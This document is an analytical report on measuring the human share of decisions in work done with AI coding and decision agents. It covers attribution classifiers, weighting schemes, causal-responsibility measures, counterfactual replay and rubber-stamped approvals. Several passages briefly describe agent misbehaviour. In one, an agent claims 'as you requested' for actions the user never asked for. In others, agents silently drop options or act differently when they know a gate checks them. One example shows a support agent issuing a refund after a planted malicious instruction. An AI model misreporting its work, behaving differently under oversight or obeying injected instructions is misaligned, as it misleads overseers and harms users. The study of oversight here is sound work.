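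The results could also be biased because a company's model is judging the company's own product. The direction is hard to guess, since the company could benefit from a high AI share, which makes the agent look capable, or a high human share, which suggests that people are in control. Much of the log is also the agent's own account of its work. If the agent writes "as you requested" before doing something the user never mentioned, a classifier might wrongly attribute the decision to the user. One safeguard is to require evidence for each label. *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes a project that used Claude Opus 5 to label agents' behaviour and accepted a label only with a matching quotation from the transcript. An auditor can then look up the passage, but the quotation does not prove that the model interpreted it correctly or that the agent did what it described.

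The 70% and 20% figures also exclude sessions in other companies' code editors, software built with Anthropic's development kits, and "headless" sessions, in which a user or a program runs a single prompt from the command line. Much of this use is automated, and Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions in these sessions, so including them would probably lower the human share. If these sessions made up 40% of the total and people made 30% of the planning decisions in them, the overall human share of planning decisions would fall from 70% to 54%.

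### Checking against human judgement

The obvious test is to have people label the same sessions, though Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the ground truth. One way around this is to ask the people who did the work. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared a language model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against 34 estimates by staff, 26 of which came from people judging their own transcripts. The model's estimates were on average within two to three times the human ones. The same approach could work for decisions, because someone who ran a session may remember whether they had an idea before the agent suggested it.

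But people may not judge their own role accurately. Ma and colleagues measured this with a five-level scale of human involvement, from H1 (an autonomous agent) to H5 (full human involvement). Higher numbers mean more human control, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy. Participants rated themselves before and after the session, and two researchers rated what each participant had done. The 12 participants with less data-science expertise rated themselves 1.08 levels higher on average than the researchers rated them. Seven of them overstated their involvement and none understated it. The eight experts' self-ratings were close to the researchers' ratings on average.

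One designer, for example, rated himself H4, or human-led, but the researchers rated his session H2, or AI-led. He sent two prompts during the session. In the first, he pasted in the task description and asked for a plan, and in the second, he asked whether the result met the requirements. Participants had rated their usual work, so an unfamiliar task could explain some of the gap. But only 4 of the 20 participants changed their rating after the session.

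Other evidence gave the researchers' ratings some support. Participants whom they rated as more involved understood their results better (a rank correlation of 0.73) but completed less of the task (−0.59). Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses because the study had only 20 people and one 30-minute task. The two raters' agreement was 0.65 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They resolved their differences by discussion. They had screen recordings and had heard participants think aloud, so raters with only a log might agree less.

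The H1 to H5 scale gives a whole session one rating, while Anthropic's classifier attributes individual decisions. A rater who considers the whole session can allow for a user who typed a lot but decided little. But a single rating cannot show that a person controlled the plan and left the execution to the agent, or which of them made a particular mistake. To check an attribution classifier, human raters would need to list the individual decisions and assign each one to the person or the agent, which is slower and gives them more to disagree about.

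Outside researchers could try this on public logs. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Developers had opted in to software that records their sessions and links them to the code they finally save. The licence allows others to build on the data, as *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) has done. People also labelled 100 of the sessions for how well they had succeeded, which suggests that people can label at least some long logs. In a replication, two people could list and assign the decisions in a similar sample and record who proposed and who approved each one. Researchers could then compare their answers with those of a classifier using Anthropic's prompt.

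SWE-chat's users are early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to be recorded, so the share of decisions they make themselves may differ from that of Anthropic's customers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on a wider range of sessions, combining 5,785 from SWE-chat with 14,789 from another public source, most of them from code editors rather than the command line. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of its usage data. That data covers Anthropic's customers, but the groups received only aggregate results, so they could not compare a classifier's labels with the text of a session.

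SWE-chat also records who wrote each line of the saved code, but this doesn't show who made the decisions. A person can decide much of a program's design by correcting the agent, without writing any of the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code. The most common type of user in those sessions was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, someone who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Across all sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, ten times as often as they interrupted it.

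The link to saved code also reveals decisions that may not appear in the conversation. In sessions where the agent contributed to the final code, people left out about 30% of the code the agent had produced. Anthropic's study could not observe whether users kept or discarded the code from a session. If a user deletes a feature that the agent chose to add and doesn't mention it, an analyst who reads only the conversation will credit the agent with a decision that the user reversed.

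## Which decisions should count, and for how much?

Even if a classifier always credits the right party, the human share depends on how the work is divided into decisions. Suppose one of the insurer's claims takes ten decisions. The manager sets the policy rule, the clerk gives the final sign-off, and the agent makes the other eight, such as which documents to request and what the loss is worth. The human share is then 20%. But if the loss consists of eleven damaged items and an analyst counts the valuation of each item as a separate decision, the same work contains twenty decisions and the human share is 10%.

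Weighting decisions by importance removes this problem, as long as the eleven valuations share the weight of the original one. Suppose the analyst gives the policy rule 20% of the weight, the sign-off 60%, and the other eight decisions 20% together. The human share is then 80% if the clerk gets credit for the sign-off, but only 20% if the agent gets it because the clerk followed its recommendation.

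Real records can show a gap nearly as wide. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model for research, covers who proposed and who selected the project's methods and parameters. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions, but in 55.4% of all the decisions they chose something AI had proposed. People both proposed and chose the option in only about 30%.

An analyst can fix the list of decisions before reading any logs or draw it up from the logs. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes both approaches in studies that give many research teams the same data to analyse. Some organisers list the choices in advance, and others work them out after the teams submit. A fixed list makes sessions comparable but leaves out choices that nobody anticipated. A list drawn up afterwards can include those choices, but an analyst who has seen the results can keep splitting and merging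 decisions until the human share looks right.

*When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten high-level decision points in agent workflows that could serve as a fixed list. Early on, an agent chooses a strategy, interprets the requirements and decides whether to revise its plan. It then decides whether to use a tool, which tool to use and what to look at next. Later it judges whether it has enough information, whether the result is right and how to recover from a failure. The tenth decision is whether to continue, stop or pass the task on. The list omits setting the goal or the policy, so an analyst who used it for the insurer would have to add the manager's part.

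Wu and colleagues drew up the list to test whether a specialised model called Jev could take over some of these decisions from an agent's main model. On 280 spreadsheet tasks, letting Jev check the results raised one model's success rate from 60% to 66% but lowered a stronger model's from 88% to 81%. In one task, Jev rejected a correct answer because some cells were blank, and the stronger model then filled them in and failed the task. The same kind of decision can therefore matter differently in different workflows, so it is hard to give each kind a standard weight.

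### Weighing what is at stake

| Weight | What it would measure for a claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | The size of the payment | A small sum can matter a lot to a poor claimant |
| Expected harm | The chance of a mistake times the harm it would do | Someone has to estimate both |
| Reversibility | Whether the insurer could undo the decision later | Some irreversible actions are trivial |
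| Effect on rights | Whether the claimant loses something they are entitled to | Rights have no natural unit |
| Dependence | How many later choices rest on this one | Everything depends on opening the file |

Of these weights, expected harm comes closest to what most people mean by a consequential decision. *CASEL* (2026) tested it by ranking the actions of tool-using agents and measuring the risk remaining among those ranked safest, where lower is better. Ranking by estimated chance of error scored 0.0105, by estimated consequence 0.0059, and by the product of the two 0.0053. Most of the improvement over chance of error alone came from the consequence estimate, so an auditor with no good estimate of error rates might lose little by weighting decisions by consequence alone.

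Reversibility is easier to judge from a log, but it is only part of consequence. If an insurer wrongly denies a claim for a ruined kitchen and pays six months late, the family has still gone six months without a kitchen. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards, and treats severity separately. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions on whether they can be reversed, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give another party lasting access or new powers.

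People with different interests may choose different weights. The insurer's finance department might weight decisions by money, while a claimant might care most about the decision that the leak was slow. In *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky actions by agents, human curators set the weights. An insurer that set its own could raise its human share just by giving more weight to the sign-off. It would be safer to have someone else fix the weights before anyone reads the log, and to publish the share under several weightings.

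If the weights differ too little, the many trivial decisions will outweigh the few serious ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool that reads internal data a weight of 0.5 and a tool that can take irreversible actions, such as wire transfers, a weight of 5. It uses a bounded formula because a simple sum would rate an agent as risky just for having dozens of read-only tools. A simple sum over actions would have the same problem. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If those calls had a weight of 5 and all the others 0.5, the irreversible ones would make up only 7% of the total. To make up half, each would need 124 times the weight of any other call.

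If the weights differ a lot, a few decisions determine the result. Suppose the insurer handles 999 claims of $1,000 each and one factory fire of $1 million. Weighted by money, the fire is about half of the total, so an auditor who credits it to the wrong party will be off by about 50 percentage points. A classifier's random errors also no longer cancel out when one decision has half the weight. POLAR gives a whole sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step instead of adding up weights. That works for deciding whether to let an agent proceed, but it can't be used to calculate the human share.

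Counting work and weighing decisions can lead to opposite descriptions of the same events. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points". They chose the targets, authorised the main escalations and approved what data to take. If decisions are weighted by harm, those few could easily outweigh everything the AI did.

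The 80–90% figure is an estimate, not a count of decisions. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical work", which is narrower than the whole campaign, and bases it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The report puts people's part at 10–20% of total effort. But in the two examples where it gives times, the AI works for hours and the operator's review takes minutes, roughly 3–5% of the combined time. Anthropic corrected its summary the next day because it had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, instead of thousands of requests, often several per second.

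Some academics doubted the figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University calls much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, finds 90% hard to believe and describes a hybrid in which "humans supervised critical decisions". Anthropic's description of the critical decisions is similar, so the dispute is mainly over how much of the remaining work counts as autonomous.

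### Choices that nobody saw

Some of an agent's decisions may not look like decisions in the log, such as picking one option without mentioning the others, dropping a hypothesis or adopting a default. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, for runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses for no visible reason. Another found out by accident that an experiment had a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000.

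A third participant's agent sometimes presented structured options with reasons, and the participant reported following the top recommendation 80% of the time. The participant made all of these decisions under the final-say rule, but the agent made at least 80% of them under the proposer rule. The recommendations may have been good, or the participant may have been deferring to the agent. The 80% figure is also one person's recollection.

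Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays a finished run as a tree, including the directions that the agent postponed or ruled out. Across 28 runs, the agent set aside about 28 options per run on average. If a user made 5 of the 10 visible decisions in such a run, the human share would be 50%, but it would fall to 13% if each of the 28 set-aside options counted as a decision by the agent. An ordinary chat log contained the same options, but the 14 researchers who tried both often could not find them in the log. The tree shows only options that the agent recorded, so it leaves out alternatives that never came up.

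Having agents do the same work several times can uncover such alternatives. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents with different personas often reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Yet 86% of the individual reports passed a methodological review by AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. An expert could therefore approve a report without knowing that other reasonable choices would have reversed its conclusion. Showing reviewers every alternative may not help, since *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large number of them can overwhelm people and hide the effects that matter.

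Users may also not realise that they have left a choice open. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested a tool that lists an agent's decisions while it works. One participant said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Another, a designer who does not code, was shown gaps in the specification of an algorithm and thought them irrelevant to her. Their original prompts would not show that the first participant had overlooked a choice while the second was content to leave it to the agent.

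An early choice by an AI can also remove options before a person sees them. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. In the most automated of three possible designs, the tool ranks the candidates and only those above a threshold get an interview. The hiring manager really does make the final choice, but only among the candidates above the threshold. If 200 people apply for one job and 20 pass, the log will show that a human made the hiring decision, although the AI alone made 180 of the 199 rejections.

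### Finding consequential decisions automatically

An auditor cannot read thousands of steps per session to find the few that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether language models can find them in software projects. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation and left the code alone. The model has to spot behaviour that the documentation no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.
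- In SilentSwap, the code departs from the documentation in five places but still passes its existing tests. For example, it might accept answers with a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The model reads the log up to that point and has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked to check.

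On FeedbackTrace, eight models working from the plain log scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision. Sun and colleagues wrote software that organises the evidence before the model reads it. This raised most of the scores, but the best was only 0.52. For three of the models, the average rate of finding at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the logs to 42% in the longest third. All eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

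Judging how much a decision matters was also difficult. FeedbackTrace labels each decision as either one the agent must disclose or one merely worth disclosing. A model drafted the labels, and human reviewers kept only 75 of the 100, so a model's weights on a finer scale would need at least as much checking.

FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user objected to, and only sessions with exactly one such decision, while a real session may have many or none. A high score would not show that a model can find choices that users never notice. For example, if the insurer tested a monitor against claimants' complaints, the test would leave out claimants who were underpaid because the agent never asked for a repair invoice and who never found out.

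## How much did the human change the outcome?

Attribution classifiers and weights both depend on someone's reading of the log. Measures of causal influence instead estimate how much the outcome depended on what the person did. Some use patterns across many cases. Others compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently or been absent.

### A human share based on uncertainty

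*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure for cases where a person and an automated aid produce a result together. The measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a result before one learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result.

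If *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the automation's output, the human share is:

H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*)

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs. H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty left after they also see the automation's output. The share is 1 when the output doesn't help predict the outcome, so the person determined it, and 0 when the output completely determines the outcome. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility and distinguish it from legal and moral responsibility.

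For the insurance example, the calculation has three steps:

- With 79% of claims paid and 21% denied, H(*Z*) is about 0.74 bits.
- The clerk reversed 20 of the 800 recommended payments (2.5%), which leaves 0.17 bits of uncertainty about each one, and 10 of the 200 recommended denials (5%), which leaves 0.29 bits. The weighted average, H(*Z*|*Y*), is about 0.19 bits.
- The human share is 0.19 / 0.74, or about 26%.

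The clerk reversed only 3% of the recommendations, but the share is much higher because rare reversals are hard to predict. The numerator also equals H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*), where *X* is the person's choice (here also the outcome). A follow-up paper by Douer and Meyer misprints this as H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*X*), which would give 23% for the clerk.

The measure does not show whether the clerk improved the decisions. A clerk who reversed 20 payments and 10 denials picked at random would also score 26%, and one who tossed a coin for every claim would score 100%. An expert who checked every claim and agreed with the agent each time would score 0, and so would a clerk who approved everything unread. A clerk who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because the agent's output would still predict every outcome.

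The 26% is also an upper limit, because the calculation above used only the agent's recommendations, while the full formula counts everything the automation did, including the information it gathered and its analysis. If the clerk reversed all the recommendations where the agent had valued the loss at over $50,000, and no others, the valuations would predict every reversal. The human share would then be 0, even though the clerk's rule had changed 30 outcomes.

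Douer and Meyer assume that the system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record shows its full range of behaviour in the right proportions. A clerk who grew tired would break the first assumption. If all 30 reversals came in the first 500 claims and the mix of recommendations stayed the same, the human share would be 42% in the first half and 0% in the second, so the overall figure of 26% would describe neither half. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilises.

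The measure has been used to predict how much a rational operator would contribute to an autonomous weapon system. The system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and the operator makes the final decision to fire. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the predicted human share is below 20%. If it is three times as good, the share is close to 0. The prediction is the same whether the operator has to authorise each strike or can only cancel it, because the model ignores time pressure. In practice, if the operator responds too slowly, the strike would not happen under the first arrangement but would go ahead under the second.

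### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. The students acted as factory inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green light showed an automated aid's classification.

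In the first experiment, 60 students each used a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong aid, which was right 87% of the time. For half of the students, the heights overlapped so much that they could judge only as well as the weak aid, while the other half could judge as well as the strong aid. The second experiment had 30 students, all with weak judgement, and two strong aids, one of which was overcautious and showed a red light for 65% of the good items. Afterwards, the students rated how much they had contributed on a scale from 1 to 7.

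| Student's judgement | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured shares rose and fell together across the six conditions, with a correlation of 0.98, but they didn't always match. In both experiments, students with weak judgement and a strong aid had a measured share more than 30 percentage points above the prediction. They trusted their own judgement too much. In the first experiment, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the aid. Raising the human share on this measure could therefore make a company's decisions worse.

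How responsible students felt closely matched their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. However, a further analysis suggested that they based the feeling more on how good the aid seemed than on how much they had contributed. The close match also contrasts with Ma and colleagues' finding that less expert users of an AI agent overstated their involvement. One possible reason for the difference is that the students did a simple task and learned after every item whether they had been right, which a claims clerk, for example, may never find out.

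None of this works for a single disputed decision, because the formula needs probabilities that can't be estimated from one case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. In its example, an alarm system reports a problem, and the probability that the problem is real is 72% based on the alarm alone. It is 1% based on the operator's own observation alone, and 8% when the two are combined optimally. The combined estimate is much closer to the operator's than to the system's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%.

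Their other measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given the combined estimate and the stakes. The operator gets the highest possible score for ignoring the alarm, even though the alarm was correct this time. To apply either measure to an insurance claim, an auditor would need to know what the clerk had seen and how strongly it pointed towards payment or denial, and a list of approvals doesn't include that information.

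### How much of a text came from the person?

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply information theory to writing. A language model can assign a probability to any text, and the less probable a text is, the more information it contains. The text usually becomes more probable once the model has the person's prompt. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is the text, the human contribution is the fraction of the information that the prompt accounts for:

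(I(*y*) − I(*y*|*x*)) / I(*y*)

For example, if a text contains 1,000 bits of information without the prompt and 700 bits given the prompt, the person contributed 30%.

Xie and colleagues tested this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They gave the models a full draft to polish, a summary, a title or a subject, and the measured human contribution fell in that order. The measure also matched people's judgements of which of two texts had more human input in 96% of 1,500 comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because they used only pairs whose scores on the measure differed by more than 10 percentage points. In real chatbot conversations, the human contribution was measured at 93% for one request to edit a text and 16% for one request for help with creative writing.

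The measure leaves out any selecting and editing that people do after the model writes the text. It is also poorly suited to decisions, because an important decision may take very few words. If a clerk types "deny" and the agent writes a two-page letter to the family, nearly all of the letter's information may come from the agent, although the clerk decided what matters most to the family.

The two information measures also differ in who gets credit by default. Douer and Meyer credit the person with whatever the machine's output leaves unexplained, while Xie and colleagues credit the machine with whatever the person's input leaves unexplained. Anything that neither the output nor the input explains, including chance, counts as human on the first measure and as AI on the second.

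### When is one vote decisive?

A common test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without a person's action. This works badly when several people agree. Suppose three reviewers vote on a large insurance payment and the majority wins. If the vote is 2–1, either of the two reviewers in favour could have stopped the payment by voting differently. If it is 3–0, no single reviewer could have, so the test implies that nobody caused the payment.

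*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action became decisive. This is sometimes called a pivotality measure. In the 3–0 vote, one other reviewer would have to switch sides, so *N* is 1 and each reviewer's responsibility is 1/2. In the 2–1 vote, *N* is 0 for the two reviewers in favour, so each has a responsibility of 1, and the dissenter has 0. In an 11–0 vote, *N* is 5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

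According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), these values roughly match how people assign responsibility. But they add up to 1.5 in the 3–0 vote and to 2 in the 2–1 vote, so they are not shares of a whole. If two of the reviewers are people and the third is an AI, adding up the people's values does not give a human share.

The values also depend on whether the votes are independent. If the AI votes first and the two people always copy it, the AI's vote alone decides the outcome, so its responsibility is 1 instead of 1/2. The record of a 3–0 vote looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know how the people would have voted if the AI had voted the other way, and could test this by planting errors in the AI's recommendations. Douer and Meyer reject the pivotality measure for human-machine systems partly because people and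 machines rarely act independently.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a clerk could have full causal responsibility for an underpayment but little blame, if nothing in the file suggested that the agent had failed to request an invoice. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

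### Dividing credit when both parties were necessary

Suppose the insurer pays a claim only if the agent recommends payment and the clerk signs. If either step were missing, the insurer would not pay, so a but-for test gives both the agent and the clerk full credit, for a total of 200%.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit into shares that add up to 100%. Each party's share is the change in the result when that party joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Here, nothing happens until both the agent and the clerk have joined, so whichever joins second gets all the credit. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half.

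*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, parties that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a party's share must depend only on what it adds to each possible group and must not fall when those additions rise. These conditions are assumptions about fairness. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the parties could act and treats each as equally likely, although at the insurer the agent always acts first. Using only the real order would give the clerk all the credit for every payment, including those the clerk signed without reading.

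The method also requires knowing what each party would have achieved without the other. Suppose that the agent alone would decide 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly, the clerk alone 800, both together 950, and a coin toss 500. Together they make 450 more correct decisions than a coin toss. The clerk adds 300 if counted first and 50 if counted after the agent, for an average of 175, or 39% of the total gain. If the clerk alone would decide only 600 correctly, the average falls to 75 and the share to 17%. The log would be the same in both cases, because the clerk never worked alone.

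Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the parties. Counting the agent as two programs, one that collects evidence and one that values the loss, reduces the clerk's share from a half to a third if a payment requires both programs and the clerk. Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that a party can receive more blame after changing its behaviour in a way that improves the overall result. An insurer that used Shapley values to assess its clerks might therefore penalise some of them for doing better.

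### Running the work again without the person

An analyst can find out what would have happened without the person by running the work again. In counterfactual replay, the analyst restores the agent to its state just before a human input, removes or replaces that input, and lets the agent continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey that covers such methods, defines the effect of an event as the original run's score minus the score of the run without the event.

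The measured effect of human input depends on what replaces it. If nothing replaces the clerk's verdicts and the insurer cannot pay without a signature, 790 payments are not made. Replacing the verdicts with automatic approval changes 30 outcomes, and replacing each with its opposite changes all 1,000. Automatic approval is the best comparison for an insurer that wants to know whether it needs the clerk, because the insurer would probably use it if it abolished the job.

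A single rerun is not enough, because an agent may act differently each time even if nothing has changed. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), models hosted by AI companies can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah's software therefore reruns the agent many times from a chosen step and compares how often each outcome occurs. It can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, swap the model or edit the conversation history. An analyst could edit the history to delete a user's message.

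Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contained a malicious instruction. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision from the step before. Rerunning from each step in turn can locate that decision, but a rerun from an early, irrelevant step also repeats the important later step, so the early one appears to matter too. Shah therefore picks the last step from which a rerun still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount.

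In a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong together, Shah's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third. The three estimates added up to very close to the correct total of 0.91. These tests used artificial problems with known answers, and the software does not cover tools with real side effects. An insurer would need simulated versions of its payment and email systems, or every rerun would send more payments and letters.

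A person's part in a session is harder to rerun than the software's. If an analyst deletes a user's first correction and reruns the session, the agent may ask a question it didn't ask originally, and the log will have no reply to it. The analyst could stop there, approve everything automatically, or have a model imitate the user, but automatic approvals or imitated replies would then partly determine the result.

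*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by simulating both parties. In its example, a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The paper estimates that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46% of this effect comes from what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards, and 54% from the override's direct effect on the patient's condition. The paper then uses Shapley values to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI.

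Records of real patients would not be enough to calculate these numbers, because several causal models can fit the same records but give different predictions of what an override would have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore have to add assumptions, including that the unobserved random influences on the patient, the clinician and the AI are independent of each other.

### What a log can settle without a rerun

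Reruns are expensive, so it helps to know when the log is enough. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study this for changes to the gate that decides which of an agent's actions may go ahead. They follow each logged run up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently from the old one. There are three possibilities:

- The gates never differ. The log already contains the result.
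- The new gate would have stopped the run. The log is enough if it records what harm had occurred by then and the organisation has decided how to score a stopped run.
- The run would have continued differently. The log does not show what would have happened next, so the analyst needs similar logged cases or a rerun from a saved state. Otherwise, the analyst can only calculate the best and worst possible results.

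This reasoning assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not act differently because it expects the new gate.

Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on 7,200 runs in which an agent typed commands into an isolated computer and no gate blocked anything. They considered two gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. From the log alone, they could say only that the agent would break the rules in 24% to 35% of runs with the first gate and in 10% to 45% with the second. They wanted to approve a gate only if the rate was at most 25%, so they could not decide on either gate from the log. They then reran only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved states. This gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% they measured by running the agent with the gates in place. The reruns needed about half as many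 agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions.

A human approver is also a gate. Zhao and colleagues tested stricter gates, whereas replacing a person with automatic approval makes the gate looser. The log shows what followed when the person approved an action, but not what a refused action would have done. Users of Claude Code rejected only 3% of permission prompts before auto mode became the default, so the log would show what followed approval for most prompts. But if refusals were independent, only 22% of sessions with 50 prompts would contain no refusal. In the other 78%, an analyst would need a rerun to learn how the session would have ended without the user's refusals.

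The agent may also behave differently if it knows someone is checking. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a gate, it gave up on its task more often than predicted from the logs. If an agent's instructions mention a human reviewer, it might therefore take more risks, or fewer, once the analyst removes that sentence. If the analyst leaves the sentence in, the rerun shows how the agent acts when it wrongly believes a person is checking.

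Replay can also measure the influence of instructions people gave before the work began. An analyst could delete the manager's rule about slow leaks and rerun all 1,000 claims. If 90 of the 200 recommended denials became payments, the rule would have affected three times as many claims as the clerk reversed. The analyst would also have to rerun the claims with the rule in place to see how many recommendations change by chance. The insurer would also need access to the same model. When Zhao and colleagues tried to reproduce 99 logged runs with a newer model, it acted differently in every one.

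## What do approval rates and review times reveal about rubber-stamping?

The insurer's clerk reversed 30 of the agent's 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 3%. An auditor who wants to know whether the clerk checked the claims or just clicked through them might start with that rate and the time each decision took, since most approval logs contain both.

The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and how often the reviewer rejects something that was right. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the fraction of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects) and *f* the fraction of good outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

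override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Four very different clerks could each reverse 30 claims in 1,000:

| AI's error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Good outputs rejected (*f*) | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 30 | 70 |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 30 | 270 |
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 3 | 97 |

The clerk in the last row reverses claims at random. The approval log cannot show which of these clerks the insurer employs, because it provides only one number and the equation has three unknowns.

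An outside estimate of the agent's error rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. Each caught error leads to an override, so that share is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If a specialist re-examines a random sample of claims and finds that the agent was wrong 10% of the time, a clerk who reverses 3% of its decisions catches at most 30% of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing these two rates, and holds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. That conclusion is fair only when the record is long, because in 50 decisions by a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that the reviewer had no errors to catch.

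A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors, because a clerk who reverses 10% of claims may be rejecting good recommendations and missing the bad ones. To measure directly what share of errors reviewers catch, an auditor needs to know where the errors are, for example by planting them.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. This gap is some of the best-known evidence of rubber-stamping. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex and look more carefully at plans.

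Many users also choose settings that let the agent act without asking them. In June 2026, about half of command-line users had a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These choices are clearer evidence than a fast click that people aren't reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions bypassed prompts from the start. Such sessions add no approvals to the 97% figure, so it leaves out much of the work of the people least interested in checking.

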